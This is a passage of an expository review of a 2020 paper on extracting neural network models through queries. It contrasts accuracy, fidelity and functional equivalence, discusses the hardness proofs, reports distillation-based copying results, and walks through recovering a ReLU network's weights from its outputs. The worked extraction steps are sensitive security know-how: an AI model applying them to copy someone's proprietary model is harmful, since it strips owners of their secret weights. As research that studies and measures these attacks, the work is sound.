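# Accuracy and Fidelity in Neural Network Extraction: The 2020 Paper by Jagielski and Colleagues

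## Three meanings of copying a model, and two proved limits

Model extraction means copying a machine learning model by someone who can send it queries but cannot read its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The victim model is usually behind an interface. For example, a company trains an image classifier, puts it on a server, and lets customers send pictures and receive answers, often for a fee. Jagielski and Papernot (2020), in *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’*, also include models that ship inside smartphones, which can answer queries without showing their internals.

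Owners keep weights secret for commercial and security reasons. Training data and engineers are expensive, and a competitor who obtains the weights gets the benefit of both for free. An attacker with the weights can also easily compute which small change to an input will make the model fail. But keeping the weights secret only helps if others can't copy the model from its answers.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2020) is about what counts as a successful copy of a model. Matthew Jagielski, of Northeastern University and Google Brain, wrote it with Nicholas Carlini, David Berthelot, Alex Kurakin and Nicolas Papernot, all at Google Brain. They posted a first version in September 2019 as *High-Fidelity Extraction of Neural Network Models* and published the final one at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2020. The new title added accuracy, and most of the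 paper depends on the difference between accuracy and fidelity.

### What the attacker can see

A classifier for handwritten digits computes ten raw scores, the logits, one for each digit. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The owner decides how much of this to reveal, and Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels of access:

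- the label of the winning class and nothing else (hard-label access);
- the winning label with its score;
- the labels and scores of the $k$ highest classes;
- the scores of all classes;
- the logits of all classes.

The full set of probabilities gives an attacker almost as much information as the logits, since $\log p_i$ differs from $z_i$ only by a constant that all the classes share. This holds for exact numbers, but an interface that rounds its probabilities to two decimals removes much of that information. A bare label gives far less information than scores do, and real services often return only the label. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, point out that a digit recogniser would normally show its user the digit and not the ten numbers behind it.

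Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks. Each hidden unit in such a network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and applies $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which lets positive values through and replaces negative ones by zero. With one hidden layer of $h$ units and a single output, the whole network is

$$f(x) = b' + \sum_{i=1}^{h} a_i\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

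As long as no unit switches between on and off, $f$ is a linear function plus a constant. The graph of $f$ therefore consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and along each crease some unit's weighted sum is zero. An input that makes one unit's weighted sum zero is called a critical point. Attacks that compute weights directly, including the one in the 2020 paper, depend on these creases.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

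Jagielski and colleagues match a different goal to each motive for copying a model. A thief wants to stop paying for the service. He doesn't need his copy to repeat the original's mistakes, and would prefer that it make fewer. An attacker on reconnaissance wants to study the victim in order to attack it later, perhaps by searching the copy for inputs that fool both models, so she needs a copy that reproduces the victim's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Below, $O$ denotes the victim (the "oracle") and $\hat O$ denotes the copy.

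The thief's goal is *task accuracy*,

$$\Pr_{(x,y) \sim D_A}\big[\arg\max \hat O(x) = y\big],$$

where $D_A$ is the distribution of real inputs $x$ with their correct labels $y$. The victim does not appear in this formula. It is merely a convenient source of labels.

The reconnaissance goal is *fidelity*,

$$\Pr_{x \sim D_F}\big[S(\hat O(x), O(x))\big].$$

This formula no longer includes the correct label. The similarity function $S$ determines whether two answers count as the same, and the paper uses agreement on the winning label throughout. $D_F$ is the distribution of inputs the attacker cares about, which could be ordinary photographs, photographs with small deliberate changes, or random noise. The same copy can score very differently on each, so a fidelity figure means little without its distribution.

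*Functional equivalence* is the limiting case:

$$\hat O(x) = O(x) \quad \text{for every possible input } x.$$

A functionally equivalent copy has exactly the victim's accuracy and a fidelity of 1 on every distribution, so this definition doesn't depend on the choice of distribution.

Suppose a victim gets 90 of 100 test inputs right, and compare three copies of it.

| Copy | Accuracy | Fidelity |
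|---|---|---|
| Repeats every answer of the victim, mistakes included | 90 | 100 |
| Makes no mistakes at all | 100 | 90 |
| Makes 10 mistakes, all on inputs the victim gets right | 90 | 80 |

The flawless classifier is the best copy for a thief, but it is less useful for reconnaissance than the mimic. The last copy is as accurate as the victim but disagrees with it on a fifth of the inputs, namely the ten that the victim gets wrong and the ten that the copy gets wrong.

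There is a general rule behind these numbers. If the victim has accuracy $v$ and the copy has accuracy $a$ on the same inputs, then

$$a + v - 1 \;\le\; \text{fidelity} \;\le\; 1 - |a - v|.$$

The lower bound holds because the models can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong, and the upper bound holds because a difference in accuracy forces some disagreement. With $a = v = 0.9$, fidelity can lie anywhere from 80% to 100%. With $a = v = 0.99$, it cannot fall below 98%. So on an easy task with ordinary test inputs, high fidelity follows almost automatically from high accuracy, and it is little evidence that the copy resembles the victim in any deeper way. The distinction between accuracy and fidelity matters more on harder tasks and unusual inputs.

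Jagielski and Papernot draw the same distinction with three lines through a scatter of points. The blue line is the victim's decision boundary, and it misclassifies four points. The green line is slightly different but classifies every point as the blue line does, including the four errors. The orange line classifies those four points correctly. The thief prefers the orange line for its accuracy, while the spy prefers the green line for its fidelity to the victim. The green line is still not functionally equivalent to the blue one, because an input between them would get different answers, though the picture shows no such input.

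### Why nobody can recover the exact weights

A copy with exactly the same weights would be a stricter goal than these three, but queries alone cannot achieve it, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, does not change the output, and even a layer of 16 units can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by some $c > 0$ and its outgoing weights by $1/c$ also leaves the output unchanged, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for positive $c$. This fails for negative $c$, because ReLU treats positive and negative inputs differently. An attacker therefore has to recover a unit's sign but not its scale.

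Answers alone can at best reveal one member of the family of networks that compute the victim's function. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) recount an earlier result that, for a typical network with one hidden layer, the members of this family differ only by reordering and rescaling. Deeper networks can have more freedom. If a later layer is switched off everywhere along a crease of an earlier one, the crease does not appear in the output, and the weights behind it can vary in ways that are neither reorderings nor rescalings. Gegenfurtner and colleagues give the complete family for typical networks with two hidden layers and a bottleneck restriction on the layer widths.

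None of this helps an owner much, because a functionally equivalent copy with other weights is as useful as the original for any purpose that depends on the model's behaviour. It does affect how to read the evidence, however. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) explains why agreement on predictions does not identify a network's parameters. Two networks can agree on a test set without computing the same function, and even if they compute the same function, their weights can differ. The impossibility also applies only to an attacker who is confined to queries. *SNIFF* (2020), a paper on attacks that cause hardware faults while the network runs, restates the taxonomy and stresses that exact extraction is impossible only in a black-box setting without such faults.

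### Earlier attacks, sorted by goal

Jagielski and colleagues used their vocabulary to sort the existing attacks, whose goals had not always been clear. Lowd and Meek (2005) recovered linear classifiers from labels alone, which the taxonomy counts as functional equivalence. Linear models are easy to extract. In their conference slides, Jagielski and colleagues note that if $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the query $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ returns the first weight. Tramèr and colleagues (2016) attacked commercial prediction services. They trained copies of linear models and small neural networks for accuracy and fidelity, and they reached functional equivalence for decision trees by tracing the paths. Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained a copy on the victim's labels to craft inputs that fool the victim, so their goal was fidelity. *Knockoff Nets* (2019) aimed for task accuracy, using the victim's output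 probabilities.

Two attacks aimed at functional equivalence for neural networks, but both needed more information than ordinary query answers provide. Milli and colleagues assumed that each query also returns the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input, and they did not implement their algorithm for recovering the weights. Batina and colleagues (2019) measured the physical emissions of a chip while it ran the network. Nobody had yet extracted a functionally equivalent neural network from query answers alone, and Jagielski and colleagues set out to do this in their 2020 paper for networks with one hidden layer.

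### A network that is zero almost everywhere

Theorem 1 of the paper shows that functional equivalence is hard to achieve in the worst case. Some networks of width $3k$ take on the order of $p^k$ queries to extract, even for an attacker who sees the logits. Here $p$ is the number of values that one input feature can take, which is 256 for an ordinary 8-bit pixel.

The proof builds a network whose output is zero except inside one tiny box. It starts with a tent over an interval $(a_i, b_i)$ of a single coordinate, made from three ReLUs:

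$$T_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - a_i) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\Big(x_i - \frac{a_i + b_i}{2}\Big) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - b_i).$$

This rises from zero at $a_i$, peaks in the middle, and is back at zero from $b_i$ onwards. Now put such a tent over each of $k$ coordinates, scale them all to height 1, and feed them to one more unit that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\text{sum of the } k \text{ tents} - (k-1)\big).$$

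If even one coordinate lies outside its interval, its tent contributes zero, the others contribute at most 1 each, and the sum cannot exceed $k-1$. The output is then zero. At the centre of the box all the tents are at full height and the output is 1. (The published proof divides each tent by $b_i - a_i$, which gives a height of only one half and would make the output zero everywhere once $k$ is 2 or more. A factor of 2 repairs this, and the argument goes through.)

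Cutting each of the $k$ coordinates into $p$ intervals gives $p^k$ separate boxes, with one possible victim for each box. A query that hits the right box identifies the victim at once. Any other query returns zero and eliminates at most one candidate, so no strategy can beat searching the boxes one by one. With $p = 256$ and $k = 10$, the network has only 31 ReLUs, but there are $2^{80}$ boxes, about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$. At a billion queries per second, the search could take 38 million years.

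Theorem 1 rules out only a general method for achieving functional equivalence with few queries. A copy that always answers zero needs no queries and agrees with the victim on all but one box in $2^{80}$, so its fidelity on uniformly random inputs is nearly perfect. If the inputs that matter do lie in the box, an attacker who has a single typical input finds the box with her first query.

The hardness result does not contradict the paper's later successful attack, because the two concern networks of different depths, though the paper's terms obscure this a little. The hard networks have two layers of ReLUs, one to form the tents and another to combine them, whereas the "two-layer" networks that the paper later extracts have only one. With a single ReLU layer, no crease can be confined to a box. Each crease is an entire hyperplane that runs across all of input space, so almost any long enough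 straight line will cross it.

### Checking that two networks are the same

Theorem 2 concerns the seemingly easier task of checking whether two networks are functionally equivalent when both sets of weights are known. Jagielski and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard when every input feature is 0 or 1. An efficient general method would also solve a large class of well-known problems for which most computer scientists believe no efficient method exists.

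The proof disguises one of those problems, subset sum, as a pair of networks. Subset sum asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Take the list 3, 5, 8 and the target 11. An input of three zeros and ones selects a subset, and the weighted sum $s = 3x_1 + 5x_2 + 8x_3$ is its total. Let the first network return zero always. Let the second put a narrow tent over the target:

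$$f_2(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 10.5) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 11) + \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 11.5).$$

The input $(1, 0, 1)$ gives $s = 11$ and an output of 0.5, so the networks differ. If we move the target and the tent to 10, no subset sums to the target, and the networks agree on all eight inputs. Anyone can check every subset of three numbers, but 300 numbers have $2^{300}$ subsets, and a fast test for equivalence would have to determine whether any of them sums to the target without trying them all.

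Later work has mostly confirmed this and made it more precise. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) covers approximate equivalence, where the outputs only have to stay within some tolerance of each other. Showing that two ReLU networks differ by more than the tolerance is NP-complete, and showing that they do not is coNP-complete. A single input is enough to prove a difference, but there is no known short proof of equivalence that works in general. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) gives a proof closely related to the 2020 one, based on the problem of splitting a set of numbers into two halves with equal sums.

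The most useful refinement is in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025), which shows that checking whether two networks with one hidden layer compute the same function is no longer hard when the inputs can be any real numbers. The method groups the hidden units by the hyperplane on which they switch and checks whether the creases in each group cancel. If they all cancel, the difference between the two networks is a linear function plus a constant, and a handful of evaluations shows whether it is zero. The networks in the 2020 proof have only one hidden layer, so the problem there is hard only because the inputs are restricted to zeros and ones. With real inputs, one could hit any target by choosing a fraction of some number in the list. Stargalla and colleagues also prove that with two or more hidden layers,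 the problem is coNP-complete even over the real numbers. The hard cases may still be rare, since Gegenfurtner and colleagues obtain a polynomial-time test for typical weights in their bottleneck networks.

An attacker does not need such a test to succeed, because she can have a perfect copy without being able to prove that it is perfect.

### Trained networks are not worst cases

Both theorems rest on networks that somebody designed to be difficult. Neither gives any reason to think that training on photographs produces a function that is zero outside one box, and the 2020 paper goes on to extract trained networks. (It also borrows a hardness result about random deep networks, which applies to attackers who learn from aggregate statistics.)

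Still, milder versions of the hidden box occur in practice. Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks, with 256 units in each hidden layer, to recognise digits and items of clothing, and measured how often each unit switched between on and off across random Gaussian inputs. For the unit that switched least in each layer, the probability of leaving its usual state fell exponentially with depth. An attacker who relies on seeing each unit switch would need exponentially many queries for such units, which undercuts an earlier claim by Carlini and colleagues that hard-label extraction takes only polynomial time. The copy can leave out units that are almost always off with little harm, but missing even one that is almost always on corrupts the weights the attacker computes for the next layer, because that unit feeds into it.

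Gaussian noise is only one way to choose queries, and a better choice might find these units sooner. Ito and colleagues instead infer them from their effect on the layer above. The resulting copy matches the victim as long as these units stay in their usual state, which they do on all but an exponentially small share of inputs. By the 2020 paper's definitions, this is near-perfect fidelity without functional equivalence, and it would be enough for most attackers.

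Numerical precision also limits extraction, and neither theorem addresses it. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), as of November 2026 the polynomial-time attacks still depend on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and on fairly small or simple ReLU networks. That paper targets a larger image network that computes with 16-bit numbers.

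## Experiments that train a copy on the victim's answers

The most common way to copy a model is to train another one on its answers. The attacker collects inputs, sends them to the victim, and keeps each answer as the label for that input. She then trains her own network on these pairs. Jagielski and Papernot point out that the owner got the model by running a learning algorithm, so an attacker should be able to get a reasonable one the same way. Using the victim's answers as labels also saves her the cost of labelling the data.

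If the victim returns probabilities, the copy learns from all of them. For a photograph of a husky, the victim might return 70% husky, 25% malamute and 5% wolf. Training minimises the cross-entropy $-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$, where $p_k$ is the victim's probability for class $k$ and $q_k$ is the copy's. The cross-entropy is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. When the same person owns both models, the procedure is called distillation, and the models are called the teacher and the student. Much of the later evidence comes from research on distillation.

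Queries may cost money, and too many may expose the attacker. Some earlier attacks reduced the number of queries through active learning, which picks the most informative inputs, often those on which the copy is least certain. Jagielski and colleagues instead used semi-supervised learning, which also trains the copy on images that the attacker never sent to the victim.

### Copying an ImageNet classifier

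The largest victim was a Facebook image classifier with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion Instagram images. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, its top prediction was correct for 84.2% of test images (top-1 accuracy), and the correct class was among its top five for 97.2% (top-5 accuracy). The attacker had ImageNet's training images but ignored their labels. She queried the victim on either about 130,000 of them (10%) or all 1.3 million, then trained standard networks on the answers. The experiments simulated the attack and did not target any company's live service.

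With 10% of the labels, most of the images are left over, and the *rotation loss* puts them to use. The attacker shows the copy each image four times, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and a second output layer has to tell which turn she applied. If $r_j$ is the probability that this layer gives to $j$ quarter turns, and $R_j$ is the operation of turning an image that far, the loss over $N$ images is

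$$L_R = -\frac{1}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=0}^{3} \log r_j\big(R_j(x_i)\big).$$

The attacker rotates each image herself, so she knows the correct rotation without querying the victim. To tell that a dog is upside down, a network has to learn something about what dogs look like. The classifier can use what the network learns this way because it shares all but the last layer with the rotation task.

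These results are for the larger of the two copies, a ResNet-v2-200. The paper doesn't define top-5 fidelity, which is presumably the share of images for which the victim's top prediction is among the copy's top five.

| Images with labels | Source of labels | Rotation loss | Top-5 accuracy | Top-5 fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ImageNet | no | 83.50% | 84.96% |
| 10% | Victim | no | 84.81% | 86.36% |
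| 10% | ImageNet | yes | 85.10% | 86.29% |
| 10% | Victim | yes | 86.17% | 88.16% |
| 100% | ImageNet | no | 93.70% | 95.11% |
| 100% | Victim | no | 94.26% | 96.24% |

In every comparison Jagielski and colleagues made, copies trained on the victim's answers did better than copies trained on ImageNet's own labels. Returning only the top five probabilities instead of all 1,000 made little difference, so hiding the rest is a weak defence.

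The gains are small, though. The 10% cut in error rate reported in the paper's conclusion is relative. With all the images, top-5 error falls from 6.30% to 5.74%. Top-1 accuracy was 61.2% with ImageNet labels, 62.5% after adding the rotation loss, and 64.5% after replacing the labels with the victim's answers. The victim's accuracy is 84.2%.

The fidelity results are even less impressive. A network trained on ImageNet's labels, without any contact with the victim, already reaches 95.11%. Querying the victim 1.3 million times adds 1.13 points, so nearly all of the agreement comes from two networks being good at the same task.

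The choice of images is also a problem. Jagielski and colleagues stress that the attacker had no access to the Instagram images, but the victim had also trained on ImageNet. In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018) describe training the network to predict hashtags, then giving it a new output layer and training all of it further on ImageNet's labelled images. The 84.2% is the score of this fine-tuned version. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, confirms both the fine-tuning and the score for Facebook's publicly released models.

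So the victim had already been trained on every image in the attacker's queries, along with its correct label. Its answers therefore probably matched the correct labels more closely than they would have on new photographs, and the attacker could have downloaded ImageNet's labels for free. Mahajan and colleagues found that the same architecture scores 4.6 points lower without pretraining on Instagram images, which gives some idea of how much accuracy an attacker could gain by copying the victim instead of training on ImageNet's labels.

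*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) compared the effects of reused and new images on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Teachers were trained on one half of the data and students on either half. Students that reused the teacher's images were more accurate, but students trained on the other half matched the teacher more faithfully. If the same holds for ImageNet, the 2020 design, which reused the victim's images, gave the copy higher accuracy and lower fidelity than new images would have.

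### Where the factor of 16 comes from

The paper's introduction describes attacks that are 16 times more query-efficient and scale to larger models. These two claims come from different experiments. The factor of 16 comes from experiments on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-10, a set of images of animals and vehicles. Both datasets have ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels.

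Here the attacker used MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that three of the five authors had helped develop. She makes several altered versions of an unlabelled image, for instance by shifting or mirroring it, and averages the copy's predictions for them. She then pushes this average further towards its most likely class and trains the copy on the result as if it were a label. MixMatch also blends pairs of images and their labels, which regularizes the copy and keeps it from memorising individual guesses.

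The victims were 97.36% accurate on SVHN and 95.75% on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the copy's accuracy, then its fidelity.

| Dataset and method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, supervised | 79.25 / 79.48 | 89.47 / 89.87 | 94.25 / 94.71 |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 95.82 / 96.38 | 96.87 / 97.45 | 97.07 / 97.61 |
| CIFAR-10, supervised | 53.35 / 53.61 | 73.47 / 73.96 | 86.51 / 87.37 |
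| CIFAR-10, MixMatch | 87.98 / 88.79 | 90.63 / 91.39 | 93.29 / 93.99 |

On both datasets, MixMatch with 250 queries beats supervised training with 4,000, which is 16 times as many. With 4,000 queries, the SVHN copy comes within 0.29 points of the victim's accuracy. This is a real improvement over supervised training, but that baseline discards every unlabelled image, and the comparison does not include earlier active-learning attacks.

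The attacker also has all of the victim's training images, but not their labels. This is a strong assumption, because a company's training images are often as secret as its weights, and most attackers would have to use images from elsewhere.

The paper also lacks a control run of MixMatch on 250 correctly labeled house numbers, a set anyone could label by hand in an afternoon. Without that run, the table shows how well MixMatch works but not how much the victim contributed, which is the number one would want when assessing a theft.

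### When accuracy and fidelity come apart

In both tables, fidelity rises with accuracy and never exceeds it by more than two points. Research on distillation nevertheless suggests that the distinction between the two goals matters for trained copies.

Stanton and colleagues used CIFAR-100 to train a ResNet-56 student on the answers of a ResNet-56 teacher. With few training images, the student was more accurate than its teacher. As they added synthetic images, the student agreed with the teacher more often but became less accurate. When the teacher was a group of three networks, which is more accurate than a single one, fidelity and accuracy rose together. This makes sense because a student that matches its teacher also copies the teacher's mistakes, and the group makes fewer mistakes than a single network.

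Results for other models are mixed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that a student's fidelity correlates strongly with how much it gains from distillation, though fidelity never reaches 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between agreement and performance in language models, and a negative one on two sets of arithmetic problems.

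*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) provides the clearest example. It compares attacks on language models, allowing each attack 1,000 queries. QEDKS, which trains on the victim's complete responses, gets the highest fidelity but not the highest accuracy, so an attacker who wants fidelity would choose it and one who wants accuracy would not. Model Leeching, which keeps only the final answers from those responses, comes close to the best accuracy but has the lowest fidelity.

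### Training the same network twice

Jagielski and colleagues tested how faithful a trained copy could be when the attacker had the victim's architecture, training images and settings. Only chance could then make the copy differ from the victim. Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, and graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same sequence, so rounding errors differ from run to run.

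Jagielski and colleagues ran this test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with ten runs for each setting. They measured agreement on ordinary test images, on adversarial examples (test images with small changes meant to fool the victim), and on random noise.

| Inputs | Same starting weights and order | Same order only | Same starting weights only | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
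| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

Knowing both seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices, raises agreement on test images by only 0.3 points. The networks are about 90% accurate, which already guarantees 80% agreement, so 93.7% is less than it sounds. The figures for adversarial examples matter more for reconnaissance, and they are much worse. (Sharing one seed looks slightly worse than sharing none, but the paper gives no error bars, and this is probably noise.)

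Jagielski and colleagues attribute the disagreement in the first column to the graphics processor alone. This holds only if the copy and the victim trained on identical labels. The paper describes a copy that trains on the victim's answers, while Jagielski and Papernot describe running the owner's algorithm twice. If the copy learned from the victim's answers, its labels differed from the victim's training labels wherever the victim had not fitted them exactly, which could explain part of the disagreement.

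Some images are harder to match than others. Jagielski and colleagues ranked the test set using several measures of how typical an image is of its class, then counted how many of their 90 trained networks agreed with the victim on each image. By the two best measures, nearly all 90 gave the same label to the more typical half of the images. The disagreements are mostly on atypical images, which is a problem for an attacker who wants a faithful copy, because a model's peculiar mistakes are likely to be on those images too.

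Later work supports the claim that tiny random differences in training are enough to make networks disagree. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 100 times for each source of randomness. Whichever source they varied, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.5 to 10.7% of test images. Changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows led to 10.6% disagreement. In one such pair, accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data and by more than 10 points after three, though both networks ended at about 90%. This explains why sharing one seed did not help in the 2020 experiments, since any remaining difference grows until it causes as much disagreement as all the others together.

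### Is the limit inherent?

The paper's abstract describes "inherent limitations that prevent any learning-based strategy" from producing a functionally equivalent copy. Experiments with one training recipe on one dataset are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

The amount of disagreement varies widely. Summers and Dinneen found about 0.5% on handwritten digits and 21% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, averaging the predictions of 20 networks reduced disagreement from 10.7% to 2.0%.

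Engineers can also remove the randomness of the hardware. Switching it off in Nvidia's cuDNN library makes runs repeatable on one machine, but Summers and Dinneen found that this made the library's operations about 15% slower. *Verde* (2025) presents a library that fixes the order of arithmetic operations so that results match across different processors. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a whole training run whose steps anyone can check bit for bit on Nvidia, Intel-type or Apple hardware.

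None of this helps an attacker much. If the owner trained the model in the ordinary way, there is no record of that run's rounding errors, so even the owner cannot repeat it exactly. If the owner used reproducible arithmetic, an attacker with the data, code and seeds could rebuild the exact weights without querying the model, but that would hardly count as model extraction.

The more serious gap in the argument is that an attacker doesn't have to repeat the victim's training. She can query the victim on as many new inputs as her access allows, including ones it never trained on, and correct the copy wherever the two disagree. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks, recommends reporting fidelity as a curve against the number of queries. The Fashion-MNIST test measured fidelity at only one number of queries.

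Jagielski and colleagues have a theoretical reason to doubt that more queries would help. Das and colleagues proved a theorem in *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019) about learners that choose a function $\psi(x, f(x))$ of an input and its label, and receive only the average of $\psi$ over all inputs, with some error. Gradient descent with approximate gradients is one such learner, as *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) explains, because a gradient is an average over the data. The labels of a deep network with random weights have almost no correlation with any function the learner might choose, so each average carries very little information. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that the number of samples such a learner needs grows exponentially with the network's depth.

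But trained networks don't have random weights. The ImageNet victim had 101 layers, and a network trained without querying it agreed with it on most images. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that gradient descent can copy a network, but we can infer little from it about the networks people want to copy.

### Copies that came closer

A very small experiment by Stanton and colleagues is a direct counterexample to the broad reading of "inherent". They trained a small network, the teacher, on 200 handwritten digits, and it misclassified about 15% of test images. They then trained an identical network, the student, on the teacher's answers to many thousands of handwritten characters. The student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images, so it must have reproduced over nine-tenths of the teacher's mistakes.

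The same approach failed on CIFAR-100, where agreement between two ResNet-56 networks stayed below 80%. The student had the capacity to match its teacher because they shared an architecture. Extra data helped only a little. Stanton and colleagues found that students often didn't match the teacher even on the images they trained on. For the smaller ResNet-20, agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000.

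They then started the student partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights. When it started a quarter of the way to the teacher's weights, training still ended in a poor solution. At three-eighths of the way, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Starting from the teacher's *initial* weights made no difference, just as in the Fashion-MNIST test. So a faithful copy exists, but gradient descent doesn't find it from far away. The two obvious remedies are to make the optimization easier or to start closer to the teacher's final weights.

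The search is easier when the copy is wider than the victim. Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, trained 20 students to imitate a toy network with four hidden units. When the students also had four hidden units, none matched it exactly. Students with at least twice as many did much better. The researchers then looked for hidden units that recurred across several students, because those are the victim's and the rest are padding. They recovered the toy network to machine precision, and 118 of 150 networks in a harder series.

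They also recovered the weights of small image classifiers, closely in most cases, though one CIFAR-10 copy was almost twice as wide as it should have been. Their learning-based strategy reaches functional equivalence or comes very close, which the 2020 abstract said no such strategy could do. It needs the victim's scores, and the computation required has so far limited it to small networks.

In 2025, Xiao, Hu and colleagues combined both ideas in *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning*. Their attacker uses a small part of her queries to estimate some of the victim's weights, starts the copy from those estimates, makes it five times wider, and then trains it for a long time on all the answers. On CIFAR-10, this raised the fidelity of one existing attack from 91.35% to 98.99%. Widening the copy was enough to reach 97.92%, which is a little surprising, since Stanton and colleagues had found that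 larger students hardly helped on CIFAR-100. The victim was wrong on 9.87% of test images, so a copy that disagrees with it on 1.01% must repeat about nine in ten of its mistakes. On Fashion-MNIST, the best copy reached 96.50% fidelity.

Xiao and colleagues say that this overturns the earlier bias against learning as a route to high fidelity, and they are at least partly right. However, their own test of ordinary training supports the 2020 result. An older attack reached at most 94.25% on CIFAR images, even with the victim's starting weights, data and settings. Better training beats that figure, but the CIFAR-10 attack was allowed 50 million queries with synthetic images, a thousand for every image in the CIFAR-10 training set. With real photographs from another dataset and far fewer queries, the improved attack reached 87.86%.

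Ordinary copying is still much worse than this. *ADS-C* (2026), which proposes a defence, first measures plain distillation without one. The student agrees with its teacher on 83% of CIFAR-10 inputs and 49% of CIFAR-100 inputs.

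## Computing the weights of a two-layer network from its outputs

In the 2020 paper's other attack, Jagielski and colleagues compute the victim model's weights directly from its outputs, much as one solves a system of equations, instead of training a copy. This avoids the disagreements with the victim that remain after training, provided the victim is simple enough and its outputs are precise enough.

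The attack requires the victim to be a "two-layer" network in the paper's sense, with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, and to have fewer hidden units than inputs. The attacker must be able to send any list of numbers as an input, even one that looks nothing like an image, and receive the logits as 64-bit numbers, which have about sixteen decimal digits of precision.

The basic idea comes from Milli and colleagues, whose attacker could ask for gradients. Jagielski and colleagues estimate each gradient from ordinary queries a tiny distance apart. Their attack has four steps, and a victim with two inputs and one hidden unit is enough to follow them all:

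$$f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 4x_2 + 2) + 1.$$

The attacker knows the form of this function but none of its five numbers.

### Finding a critical point

Along a straight line through input space, each unit's weighted sum changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero once, unless the line is parallel to that unit's crease. The output along the line consists of straight segments with one bend per unit, and each bend is a critical point.

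Jagielski and colleagues locate a bend by measuring the output and its slope at both ends of an interval, extending the two segments, and calculating where they meet. This is faster than repeatedly halving the interval, which adds only one binary digit of precision each time.

In the example, let $x_2 = 0$ and let $x_1$ run from $-3$ to $1$. At the left end the output is 1 and the slope is 0. At the right end the output is 13 and the slope is 6. The lines $y = 1$ and $y = 6x_1 + 7$ meet at $x_1 = -1$, where both equal 1. The attacker queries $(-1, 0)$ and gets 1, which confirms the bend. If the interval had contained several bends, the output would almost certainly have differed from the predicted value, and she would have split the interval and tried again. Five queries locate a bend with more than 20 bits of precision.

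### Reading weights from a change in slope

At a critical point one unit is about to switch, while all the others behave linearly nearby. The attacker takes a small step $\epsilon$ forwards and backwards along input $j$ and computes

$$\frac{f(x + \epsilon e_j) + f(x - \epsilon e_j) - 2f(x)}{\epsilon} = a_i\,|w_{ij}|,$$

where $e_j$ is a step of length 1 along that input, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ into the switching unit $i$, and $a_i$ is the unit's outgoing weight. The other units cancel out, because whatever they add on one side they take away on the other. Unit $i$ contributes on one side only.

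The toy victim has no other units to disturb, so a step of length 1 will do. The output at $(-1, 0)$ is 1.

| Direction | Output one step forwards | Output one step back | Size of slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 1 | 13 | 12 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 1 | 7 | 6 |

The second weight is therefore twice the size of the first. If their signs were equal, the two effects would add up to 18 in the diagonal step, but they partly cancel and leave 6, so the signs are opposite. The weights are proportional to $(1, -2)$. Since the weighted sum is zero at $(-1, 0)$, the bias on this scale is 1. The true scale stays unknown, but it isn't needed, because rescaling a unit leaves the function unchanged.

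### Deciding which side is on

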